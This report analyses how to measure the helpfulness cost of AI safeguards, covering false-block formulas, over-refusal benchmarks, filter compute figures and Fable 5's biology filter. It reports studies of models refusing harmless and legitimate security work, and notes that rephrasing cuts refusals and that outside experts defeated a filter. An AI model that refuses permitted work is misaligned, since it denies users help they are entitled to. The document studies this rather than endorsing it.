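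| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| Lost capability | Score without the safeguard − score with it |
| False blocks | Requests × false-block rate × value per request × share not recovered |
| Delay | Days by which the launch slips × (daily value of the new model − daily value of what people use meanwhile) |
| Computing | Requests × computing cost per request × extra share that the safeguard adds |
| Withheld features | Legitimate users shut out × (value of the feature to each − value of their best substitute) |

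*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the "safety tax" using the same subtraction as the first formula, but sets negative results to zero. That is harmless for a model's true ability, but measured scores contain random error. Suppose a safeguard has no effect on any of ten benchmarks, and each measured difference has an error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The plain differences will average about zero. If the analyst first sets the negative ones to zero, the average will be about 0.8 points, and the safeguard will seem to reduce performance.

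A drop in score also doesn't measure the resources needed to reverse it. Leike suggests estimating how much extra computing would restore the score. If the aligned model has to produce two answers to every question and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing, which is a 100 per cent tax. He says that producing four answers for a tenth of tasks is a 40 per cent tax, but by the logic of his first example it should be 30 per cent, because only three of the four answers are extra. The method doesn't work for a filter's blocks, since extra attempts don't help if the filter stops them all. A developer that has restored the score with extra computing should count the computing but not the lost score.

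The time spent on a safeguard reduces helpfulness only if it postpones the launch, so safety training that finishes while the developer is still waiting for computing capacity doesn't count. Developers can also often choose between delaying a model and releasing it with a filter that blocks some harmless requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters sent most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model. Waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Adding the helpfulness lost through that delay to the helpfulness lost through the cruder filter would overstate the total, because Anthropic could choose only one of the two.

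Withheld features differ from false blocks because the developer intends the block. After Anthropic refined the filter in August, Fable 5 still would not do professional work in virology, toxicology or molecular design. This loss barely shows up in records of blocked requests, since a biologist who knows that the model won't help soon stops asking. Fewer users are shut out if the developer offers verified access, which means checking who users are and then relaxing the filter for them, but some still go without the model's help for months while they wait for approval.

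### One billion requests

Suppose a model receives one billion legitimate requests a year and a filter wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of them. The average answer is worth 50p to the user, and users recover 60 per cent of the lost value in other ways. The yearly loss is

1,000,000,000 × 0.005 × £0.50 × (1 − 0.6) = £1m.

The filter blocks five million harmless requests and costs a tenth of a penny per request, so an opponent can accurately cite the first figure and a supporter the second.

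The cost of extra computing can easily matter more. If a service handles a billion requests a year at 1p each, a filter that increases computing by 24 per cent costs £2.4m a year, while one that increases it by 1 per cent costs £100,000.

The share that users recover is the easiest input to overlook. Asking again seems to achieve little. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) took harmless prompts that six current models had refused and gave each one to the same model four more times. Depending on the model, between 2 and 15 per cent of the prompts got a mixture of answers and refusals. These figures are rough, because a looser rule for borderline replies raises them to between 22 and 35 per cent.

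Rephrasing a refused request works better. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied how three models from 2024 handled 2,390 requests from student teams defending computer systems in a competition. When students mentioned that they were authorised to do the work, the models refused 21.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the mention, refusals of the same tasks fell by more than a third, to 13.7 per cent. Few users would think of deleting that reassurance, and Campbell and colleagues point out that an automated agent may not be able to rephrase at all.

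When a safeguard blocks a request and a weaker model answers instead, the user still gets whatever the weaker model's answer is worth. Any extra time or money the user spends should be subtracted from that value. For example, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology filter stops before the model produces any output.

The calculation above also treats all users alike. Here is the same billion requests, with about the same overall false-block rate, when security professionals suffer much of the harm:

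| Group | Requests | False-block rate | Value per request | Share not recovered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security professionals | 10m | 20% | £5.00 | 60% | £6.0m |
| Everyone else | 990m | 0.3% | £0.50 | 40% | £0.6m |

The total is now £6.6m, and 1 per cent of the requests account for nine-tenths of it. These figures are invented, but real losses can be just as uneven. Campbell and colleagues found that the models refused 12.2 per cent of requests overall, 43.8 per cent of those about making systems harder to attack, and none about analysing logs. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that one restriction on Fable 5 would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The restriction targeted the development of frontier language models, so the affected traffic came mainly from AI researchers and developers.

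A single refusal can also cost far more than £5. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes how Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by an OpenAI model. The company's usual cloud model refused the forensic work, so staff had to switch to a less restricted one, which slowed their response. Bianco, who writes for Cisco's security research group, gives no refusal rate but advises security teams to record their own. Those records would show how often models refuse security work, which overall averages hide.

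### Benchmarks and over-refusal tests

The cleanest way to measure a safeguard's effect on helpfulness is to run the same model on the same questions with and without it. Anthropic made this possible in principle by offering Fable 5's underlying model to selected customers as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. Outside testers could not get Mythos 5, so they could test only Fable 5.

How testers score blocked questions can greatly change a model's results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports two sets of scores from the testing company Vals AI. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent when a weaker model answered the questions that its filters caught, and 55.56 per cent when those questions counted as failures. The same change lowered Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14 to 74.92 per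 cent, so an average over many subjects can hide a large drop in one of them. Neither pair of scores shows how much the filters reduced the model's performance, because nobody outside Anthropic could test the model without them.

Ordinary benchmarks contain few questions that a filter would mistake for dangerous ones, so researchers have built over-refusal test sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. XSTest is one of the oldest, OR-Bench is much larger and has a "hard" subset, and FalseReject is newer. Jordan ran several of these test sets on six current models, including Claude Opus 5, and used two other AI models to judge each reply.

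| Test set | Harmless prompts | Refusals written by the model, lowest to highest of six models | Further prompts stopped by Opus 5's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4–2.8% | 1.2% |
| OKTest | 300 | 0.3–1.7% | 0% |
| PHTest | 2,027 | 1.5–5.7% | 3.3% |
| EVOREFUSE | 582 | 2.2–11.9% | 10.1% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2–32.8% | 17.4% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2–45.2% | 13.0% |

XSTest and OKTest now hardly distinguish between current models, so a good score on them proves little. On OR-Bench-Hard, the filter accounts for almost three-quarters of Opus 5's refusals (last column). A developer could remove those by retuning the filter, without retraining the model.

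Two papers that report an "XSTest score" may have measured different things. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) averages the result on 214 of the XSTest prompts with the result on a filtered part of OR-Bench. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) combines wrongly refused harmless prompts with wrongly answered harmful ones, so the score can get worse even when the model has not become less helpful. That paper also treats partial answers inconsistently, counting a safe partial answer as a success on FalseReject but a partial refusal as a failure on XSTest.

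A graded scale would be more informative. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses five steps, ranging from a direct answer to a reply that refuses even safe related requests. In between is a partial answer that may offer a useful alternative. An analyst could assign each step the fraction of value lost and use the average in the false-block formula.

Software that detects refusals by searching for stock phrases can overstate or understate how often a model refuses. In Jordan's study, it put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8 per cent, compared with the judges' 20.9 per cent, because the model often opens with a stock refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, the software found a rate of 7.0 per cent, compared with the judges' 11.5 per cent.

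Campbell and colleagues also used phrase-matching software. In a check of 200 replies, the software counted half as refusals, while human readers counted 35 per cent. The researchers conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, but the check doesn't establish that. The software flagged only 12.2 per cent of replies overall, so the 200 weren't typical. The agreement figures imply that about a third of flagged replies were not refusals and about 5 per cent of unflagged ones were. If those error rates held across the full set, the errors would roughly cancel out, leaving a refusal rate of about 12 per cent.

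### Real traffic and trials with users

Developers can sample their own traffic to estimate how often real users send such prompts, which test sets don't show. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to block help with weapons and tested on 5,000 conversations from its consumer service. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic described as not statistically significant. The sample covered only free accounts and one paid consumer plan, so it could not measure losses among business customers.

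Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a later version on far more data. They used a "shadow deployment", in which the filter runs on live traffic and records what it would have blocked, but blocks nothing. It flagged 0.05 per cent of traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but some of the flagged requests may have been dangerous. Unless somebody reads them, we know only that false blocks made up at most 0.05 per cent of traffic. A shadow deployment also can't show whether users would have rephrased, accepted a weaker answer or left, because they never saw a block.

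How often a safeguard appears to trigger depends as much on the unit counted as on the sample. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. If a typical session contains 20 requests and each affected session contains one block, the filters blocked less than 0.25 per cent of requests. A user whose session depended on the blocked request will think the per-session figure fairer.

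A survey of users will miss most of the helpfulness lost to a hidden safeguard, because a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the filter or the model is at fault. Fable 5's restriction on developing frontier language models was at first hidden from users. Anthropic explained that a hidden safeguard could be aimed more narrowly and would produce very few false positives (reproduced in Willison, 2026). It then apologised and made the restriction visible.

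A randomised trial would measure the loss in helpfulness most directly. The developer would give some users a model with the safeguard and others one without it, then compare how many tasks they finish and how long they take. Unlike the other methods, this would capture rephrasing, frustration and users who give up. No developer appears to have published such a trial. One obstacle is that the second group would have an unprotected model, although a developer could compare a strict setting with a looser one, or test only verified users.

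The trial would also have to be large. Suppose people complete 80 per cent of tasks without a filter, and the filter permanently blocks 0.5 per cent of tasks at random, which lowers completion to 79.6 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the developer would need nearly 160,000 tasks in each group. A company with a billion requests could easily run a trial of that size, but a university would find it very hard. Even then, the average would not show a loss among security researchers, so the developer would need to recruit enough of them to analyse separately.

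Leike cites a simpler user test in which people compared answers and preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The result shows how much instruction-following training can add, but he notes that the test doesn't measure any helpfulness lost by refusing legitimate requests.

### How accurate numbers can produce an inflated claim

A developer can exaggerate how much a safeguard reduces helpfulness without misreporting a measurement, for example by tuning the safeguard badly. Sun and colleagues' safety training made a small reasoning model refuse an average of 47.67 per cent of harmless prompts on three over-refusal test sets, up from 4.67 per cent. When they added harmless examples to the training, the rate fell to 22.33 per cent, and the average safety score fell only from 98.99 to 96.05. A developer that tested only the first version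 could truthfully report an increase in refusals more than twice as large as necessary.

Poor tuning needn't be deliberate, and it may be temporary. Anthropic knew that Fable 5's first biology filter was too broad, and the August update cut biology-related diversions by about 85 per cent in its tests. An estimate of the year's lost helpfulness based on the first few weeks would have been far too high. If a developer published how many harmless requests were blocked and how many dangerous ones were caught at several settings, readers could see whether it had chosen an unusually bad setting.

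The right baseline is the model the developer would have released without the rule, not an unrestricted one. If the developer would have blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless requests anyway, the rule adds one million false blocks in the example above, not five million. Counting every filtered question as a failure is accurate for business customers who haven't turned on fallback, but it exaggerates the loss for people using Anthropic's own apps, where fallback is automatic.

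Hand-picked prompts can inflate a claim even more. Filter blocks and written refusals together stopped Opus 5 from answering 1.6 per cent of harmless prompts on XSTest and 28.7 per cent on FalseReject. Multiplying the FalseReject rate by a billion requests a year gives 287 million false blocks, but ordinary users seldom write prompts like the ones in that set. Over-refusal sets are useful for comparing models or versions of a filter, but the rate used in the formula has to come from a sample of traffic.

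Finally, a developer can present its most expensive design as the only one. Anthropic's first weapons filters added 23.7 per cent to the compute needed to run the model. The next design was harder to defeat but used even more. Anthropic's summary mentions a "50% increase in compute", which a reader could take to mean half the compute needed to run the model. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the figure is relative to the earlier filters. They then screened all traffic with a check that needs very little compute and sent only suspicious exchanges to a larger filter, which cut the added compute to about 1 per cent. OSHA's formaldehyde forecast also treated an expensive design as the only one.

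The 1 per cent figure is relative to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model. The same filter would add a bigger percentage to the cost of running a small one.

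## What AI safeguards have been found to cost

For most safeguards whose drawbacks researchers have measured, those drawbacks shrank as methods improved, as happened with Anthropic's weapons filters. The size of the improvement varies widely, and sometimes one drawback replaced another. One training method, for example, stopped damaging a model's reasoning but still made it refuse more harmless questions. Nearly all the figures come from the people who built the safeguards, and they often tested them on only a few models.

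### Safety training

OpenAI documented one of the first such losses in performance in 2022. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on human feedback to make InstructGPT, the model became worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in made the losses much smaller, though it did not eliminate them, and people liked the answers no less. The training mainly aimed to make the model follow instructions, so only part of the loss was due to safety.

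Later work on ordinary language models found much the same. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues, who measured losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering after training on human feedback. Of the remedies they tried, model merging worked best but still left a slight loss. Merging usually means averaging a model's parameters from before and after the training.

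Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found far larger losses in reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. They trained s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe replies. They used two versions of the training data, one in which every reply was a short stock thought followed by a refusal and one in which the replies contained long reasoning. They tested the model on mathematics and graduate-level science after training.

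The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but they lowered the model's average reasoning score from 63.4 to 32.5, below the 40.8 its parent model scored before reasoning training. The longer replies lowered the score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31 per cent of harmful questions, down from 60 per cent. For each percentage-point reduction in harmful answers, the reasoning score fell by about 0.52 points with the short refusals and about 0.24 with the longer replies. On another model, LIMO32B, the longer replies lowered the science score by 8 points and did not reduce harmful answers.

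Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when a developer trains a model to reason before training it to be safe. But their safety training was very crude. It took 10 to 15 minutes on eight graphics processors and included no harmless questions or reasoning problems, which might have preserved the model's other skills.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that safety training weakened reasoning largely because it made one model imitate another's writing. They had the model rewrite each safe reply in its own words before training on it, keeping the original where the rewrite rambled or turned into a comment on the task. On a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, ordinary training on short refusals reduced the average reasoning score from 57.8 to 18.5. With the rewritten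 replies, the score fell only to 48.7, avoiding about three-quarters of the loss. With two other sets of safety data, rewriting avoided 58 per cent and 20 per cent of the loss, so the benefit depends heavily on the data.

Sun and colleagues changed the training itself. They rewarded the model for safe answers and for solving reasoning problems at the same time, and corrected any safety update that would have harmed reasoning. At each step, the training software calculates a direction *s* in which to move the model's parameters to improve safety, and a direction *r* that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, meaning that their product *s*·*r* is negative, the software replaces *s* with

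*s′* = *s* − (*s*·*r* / |*r*|²) × *r*.

This removes only the part of *s* that points away from *r*. If safety lies to the north-west and reasoning to the east, the corrected step goes north. The guarantee is only approximate, because a step of any real size can still do some damage, and the possible damage grows with the square of the step's size.

The table compares the results. The studies used different tests, so scores for different models are not comparable.

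| Model | Safety training | Average reasoning score | Safety result |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | Short refusals | 63.4 → 32.5 | Harmful answers 60.4% → 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B | Longer reasoned replies | 63.4 → 56.3 | Harmful answers 60.4% → 30.8% |
| s1.1-7B | Short refusals | 57.8 → 18.5 | Safe answers 38.3% → 99.5% |
| s1.1-7B | Short refusals, reworded by the model | 57.8 → 48.7 | Safe answers 38.3% → 96.3% |
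| DeepSeek distilled 7B | Joint rewards for safety and reasoning | 65.5 → 64.8 | Safety score 44.0 → 92.8 |
| DeepSeek distilled 14B | Joint rewards for safety and reasoning | 73.4 → 73.8 | Safety score 65.8 → 94.3 |

The method also worked on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 86.6 to 85.3. The correction formula explains only part of why the models kept their abilities. When Sun and colleagues left it out, the 7B model still scored 90.6 on a mathematics test, compared with 93.1 with the correction and 92.8 before any safety training.

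The loss of reasoning ability from safety training has fallen from about two-thirds of the score in the worst case to about a point with the best method. But that method had other drawbacks. The 7B model's score on a coding test dropped from 39.8 to 33.7, which its average score doesn't show. The model also refused far more harmless prompts than before, even after the researchers added harmless examples to the training. Development became more expensive too, because training the largest model took 1,024 processors, compared with the eight that Huang and colleagues used. The rise in refusals may be avoidable, since *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that reduced such refusals and preserved mathematics scores.

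### Alignment pretraining

Developers can also intervene earlier, by changing the text a model learns from before they train it as an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of them, about 1 per cent of the text was synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well when facing a high-stakes choice. On two-option questions about such choices, the share of misaligned answers was 45 per cent for the ordinary model and 9 per cent for the model trained on the documents throughout.

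All the models received the same further training before being compared on seven tests of general ability. The ordinary model averaged 49 per cent, and the model given synthetic documents throughout its earlier training averaged 45 per cent. Two versions given the documents only near the end of that earlier training averaged 47 per cent.

Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax, which is a little generous, because four points is about a twelfth of the ordinary model's score and the losses were concentrated in a few tests. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, the score fell from 66 to 55 per cent, when guessing would give 50. On an easy science test it fell from 85 to 74. Adding the documents late preserved most of the science score but reduced MMLU from 53 to 47.

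None of these differences is certain. Each full training run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so the researchers did only one per version and can't say how much the scores vary by chance. They also point out that the makers of the ordinary training text had tuned it on several of the same tests, so almost any addition might lower the scores.

Adding the documents late took about a tenth as much synthetic text. After further training, one late version gave misaligned answers 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model that had the documents throughout. Adding them late also appeared to avoid two of the four points of lost ability, but that difference is small enough to be chance. Nobody has shown whether the loss would be larger or smaller in a frontier model, which has many times more parameters and goes through much more training afterwards.

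### Filters

Anthropic has published the most detailed series of cost figures for any one safeguard, covering its Constitutional Classifiers. These filters are language models that check requests and answers. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

*Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the prototype, which was designed to prioritise robustness, refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Anthropic's engineers then greatly expanded the list of permitted topics, adjusted the filters' blocking thresholds, and used smaller models for the checking. The improved method refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic when it covered the same weapons topics as the prototype.

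The much better-known figure of 0.38 per cent comes from a version that covered only chemical weapons. Better engineering reduced refusals about 25-fold. The drop from 44 per cent to 0.38 per cent is more than 100-fold, but part of it comes from the narrower coverage. The remaining false blocks were also spread unevenly, with a more noticeable increase for people asking harmless questions about chemistry.

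Anthropic used list prices to calculate its 2025 figure of 23.7 per cent for the added computing cost. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges, the average input was about 19,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the average output about 600. Because the inputs were so much longer than the outputs, the figure depends mostly on the price of having a small model read the input as a percentage of the price of having a larger model read it.

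Cunningham and colleagues compared that generation of filters with three later designs. The table shows how much computation each design uses, as a percentage of what the older filters use.

| Design | Computing cost | Production requests refused | Serious weaknesses found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for input and output | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 queries |
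| A cheap filter, then a larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 queries |
| A probe, then a filter if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 queries |

If the older filters added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running a model, the last design adds about 0.8 per cent, which is consistent with Anthropic's claim of roughly 1 per cent. Most of the final saving came from the probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the protected model already produces while writing its answer. In an example from the paper, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate model needs about 8 billion. The probe sends only about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the filter that needs more computation. Newer models and better software also lowered the cost. In the third design, replacing the main filter with an updated one cut that filter's running cost to a third.

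The fall in refusals is less impressive than the fall in computing. Anthropic announced an 87 per cent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. In the same paper, the refusal rate on production traffic fell from 0.073 to 0.050 per cent, or about a third. The final design also refuses more requests than the two before it. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the designs did not all protect the same model.

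A filter's false-block rate is also partly the developer's choice. In 2025, Anthropic set limits on how many harmless prompts the filters could block, then chose the thresholds that caught the most dangerous prompts within those limits. For the first three designs in the table, it adjusted the filters to refuse 0.1 per cent of a public collection of conversations. A low false-block rate by itself therefore doesn't show that a filter has improved. Anthropic's does seem to have improved, because its testers found fewer serious weaknesses per query at similar or lower refusal rates. But the last design's figure is based on a single weakness, so this test doesn't show whether that design is more robust than the third.

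Anthropic also paid outside testers to find those weaknesses. It paid $95,000 for their work on the prototype and another $55,000 in prizes after a public demonstration in February 2025. These sums are small for a company of its size, though they don't include the cost of its own staff.

### Safe completions

A developer can also lose less helpfulness when a model refuses by having it offer something useful instead. OpenAI adopted this approach in 2025 for GPT-5. Its earlier training had taught models to judge whether a request was harmful and then either answer or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training based on the safety and helpfulness of the answer instead. The model loses reward in proportion to how dangerous its answer is, and gains reward for helping directly or indirectly, for example by suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal. A user who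 asks about a hazardous chemical might then get general information without instructions for making it.

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, and reports that GPT-5 was substantially more helpful, was safer on questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses, and made less severe mistakes when it did fail. Human and automated judges both preferred GPT-5's approach.

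GPT-5 was also a newer and more capable model than o3, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the change in safety training. OpenAI's controlled experiments are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion. In the false-block formula, safe completions mainly reduce the share of value that users fail to recover. A benchmark that counts every incomplete answer as a refusal would miss most of that benefit.

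*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Under its own method, a model refuses the same requests as before, and only what the user receives with the refusal changes. A user with a legitimate but forbidden request would still not get the answer, but might learn why and what to try next.

### Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used filters much more broadly than before. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide on Anthropic's developer site, lists three blocked areas: offensive cybersecurity, laboratory methods and molecular mechanisms in biology, and attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking. It describes the safeguards as "deliberately conservative".

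The biology filter caught many harmless questions. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports that The Verge and Business Insider tested the model and found that it sent "What are mitochondria" to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It did the same with questions about mRNA vaccines and the basic mechanisms of cancer. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, said the filter was triggering on practically the first message of new sessions in Anthropic's coding tool.

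Anthropic defended the trade-off by arguing that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic. It refined the filter in August and now sends diverted requests to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Users whose requests are still diverted therefore lose less, because they get an answer from a better model.

Professional users have gained less. On its support page, Anthropic still does not recommend Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, for professional biology research or drug development. It says both can help with routine cybersecurity, but that users should expect "high fallback rates". That is consistent with the trouble Hugging Face's staff had during the July break-in, and with the refusals Campbell and colleagues measured in models from 2024. Nobody appears to have published a similar measurement for Fable 5, so it isn't possible to say whether safeguards now hinder professional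 users more or less than before.

Anthropic has also extended the restrictions to more models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have filters for cybersecurity, biology, the development of frontier language models, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). The filters check everything the model reads, including files and web pages, so a user can trigger one without typing anything suspicious. Anthropic is trying to reduce false blocks by retuning the filters and considering how much it trusts the account. The loss of helpfulness per request may therefore fall while the total loss rises, because the filters now cover more requests.

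### How quickly cheaper computing offsets the cost

AI itself is becoming cheaper so fast that a fixed percentage of extra computing soon looks small. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a safeguard adds a share *h* to the cost of running a model, the number of years needed to offset it is

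*t* = ln(1 + *h*) / ln(13).

For an overhead of 24 per cent, *t* is 0.084 years, or about a month. For 1 per cent, it is about a day and a half. The rate at which costs fall varies widely between tests. On one science test, the cost per question fell about 750-fold in under 18 months, a rate that would offset the 24 per cent overhead in less than three weeks.

Suppose a developer spends £10m a year running a model and a filter adds £2.4m. A year later, the same ability would cost about £770,000 and the filter about £185,000. A developer that says its customers can't afford a 24 per cent overhead therefore has to explain how they afforded the whole service a month earlier, when it cost more.

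Falling prices don't eliminate the overhead, though, because a rival without the filter benefits from them too. It can still offer the same ability for about a fifth less, or reach any given price a month sooner. A law removes that advantage only if it applies the safeguard to all competitors, not just one country's developers. Falling prices also don't help a chemist whose question the filter blocks. And developers tend to spend the savings on larger models rather than keep selling the same ability, so their total computing bill may not fall.

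### Overestimates or early versions

These cases resemble the pollution record, in which engineers repeatedly found cheaper ways to comply. But the studies of pollution rules compared a forecast with a later cost, while most of the AI figures compare one version of a safeguard with another. The 44 per cent refusal rate was measured on a prototype. Anthropic said that a system with such problems might not be practical to deploy, but it did not predict that any filter robust enough to be useful would refuse that much. Its later filters therefore don't show that it had overestimated how much such a filter would refuse.

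A forecast based on the prototype could have been badly wrong. A developer that opposed a mandatory weapons filter could have told a regulator, accurately, that its best available filter refused 44 per cent of requests. With the improved method, that figure would have been about 25 times too high. The RAND forecast for CFCs went wrong in the same way.

A few researchers came closer to making a prediction. Huang and colleagues thought the trade-off between safety and reasoning seemed unavoidable with their training pipeline, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* defines the safety tax as a loss that will "inevitably" occur. The later results count against the strong form of this view. Xie and colleagues kept the same pipeline and avoided much of the loss, and Sun and colleagues' 14B model lost nothing on average. But neither prediction included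 a number, so nobody can measure how far off it was.

The trend may also look better than it is. Researchers who propose a new method have a reason to compare it with a weak one, such as an early version designed without attention to helpfulness. Teams that fail to reduce a cost are also less likely to publish. The first measured cost of a new safeguard is therefore probably a poor guide to its cost after a year of work, particularly if its designers had not yet tried to reduce it. The cost of a third or fourth version, such as the 1 per cent computing cost, has much less room to fall.

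### Why costs could rise

Attackers study a filter and adapt to it, whereas a power station's sulphur does not change after an engineer learns how to remove it. After testers found weaknesses in Anthropic's 2025 filters, the company's engineers moved to a more expensive design, and only later made that approach cheap. Experts working outside the bounty programme still defeated the third design, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Each round of attacks could raise the cost again, at least until engineers find a way to bring it down.

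A stricter target would also mean blocking more harmless requests, because any given filter has to block more of them to catch more dangerous ones. Anthropic limited the false blocks and accepted whatever protection it could get within that limit. A regulator might instead require a certain level of protection, however many harmless requests were blocked. The prototype shows how much helpfulness a developer can lose when it puts robustness first.

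More capable models may also need protection in more areas. Anthropic's last design refused 0.05 per cent of requests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 around the end of 2025. Six months later, Fable 5's filters may have blocked up to 0.25 per cent, five times as many, assuming a typical session contained 20 requests. Anthropic considered Fable 5 more dangerous, so it chose to block much more of biology and cybersecurity. Any increase reflects that choice rather than a decline in Anthropic's ability to build filters.

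A higher cost of this kind may still be proportionate, because the risk that the safeguard removes has grown too. But it means that neither developers nor regulators can assume the downward trend of the past two years will extend to the next model. The trend is most reliable for the cost of doing the same job on the same kind of model. It gives little indication of the cost of a new job, such as protecting a model that can do professional work in virology while still letting virologists use it.

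## How to judge a claim that safety costs nothing or pays for itself

Some companies and researchers claim that a safety measure costs nothing, or even leaves the firm better off. In AI, this is the claim of a negative alignment tax. It can mislead a regulator as badly as an inflated cost estimate can, because a regulator who wrongly thinks a safeguard costs nothing may impose a loss on users without weighing it.

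### The Porter hypothesis

Economists have argued about the same claim for pollution rules since 1991, when Michael Porter of Harvard Business School wrote that strict environmental rules often make firms more competitive. Porter and van der Linde (1995) argue in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* that pollution is often wasted material, so a firm that must cut it will look harder at how it makes its products and may find savings. Innovations that only make pollution control cheaper can reduce the cost of a rule but never make it profitable, so the hypothesis depends on innovations that also improve the product or the process. When Dow Chemical had to close some waste-water ponds, for example, it redesigned a process for $250,000 and saved $2.4m a year.

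Goodstein and Hodges give a similar case in The American Prospect. Nortel, a telecommunications company that had used CFCs as a cleaning agent, spent $1m on new equipment when the phase-out began and saved $4m on waste disposal and CFC purchases. The size of the saving again depends on the baseline. The phase-out was making CFCs scarcer, so part of the saving may have come from avoiding a price rise that the phase-out caused.

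The standard objection is that firms would already have made any profitable change. Economists like to say that nobody finds a $10 bill on the ground, because somebody else would have picked it up. For this reason, Simpson thinks it is unreasonable to expect a negative cost in advance, though he accepts that a firm forced to look for new methods may occasionally find one that raises its profits.

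Porter and van der Linde reply that managers have limited attention and poor information. They cite an EPA programme that advised companies on efficient lighting. Nearly 80 per cent of the reported upgrades paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies had not made them before joining.

*The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) reviews other replies. A manager may keep postponing a profitable investment because the cost comes now and the benefit later. Firms may also underinvest in research that rivals can copy, in which case a rule that binds every firm can leave them all better off. In another model, managers exaggerate the cost of new technology to their own bosses to keep some of the gains for themselves. If that happens in AI companies, a chief executive could unknowingly give a regulator an inflated figure.

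These replies explain how a rule could pay for itself, but not how often one does. Ambec and colleagues separate a weak version of the hypothesis, that rules spur innovation, from a strong version, that the innovation often more than covers the cost of the rules. They find good support for the weak version. The strong version did worse in a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven countries. Rules led to innovations that helped business performance, but not by enough to outweigh the rules' direct harm to it. Timing may matter, since a study of industry in Quebec found that stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year but had more than made up the loss by the fourth.

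Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, argue that offsets cover the full cost of regulation only in special cases. *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, in The Wilson Quarterly, reports that they compared $102bn of American spending on pollution control in 1992 with estimated offsets of less than $2bn. They also point out that regulators cover hundreds of thousands of firms, so anyone who looks for success stories will find some.

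The estimate that offsets are 2 per cent may be too low. Goodstein and Hodges report a later study, from the same institute where Palmer and colleagues worked, which estimated that each dollar of reported environmental spending really cost firms 13 cents on average, which is still a net cost. Plastics makers saved money, while steelmakers lost slightly more than a dollar for each dollar reported. The two studies' estimates are so far apart that the researchers were presumably counting different things, and a regulator should ask what an "offset" includes before using either.

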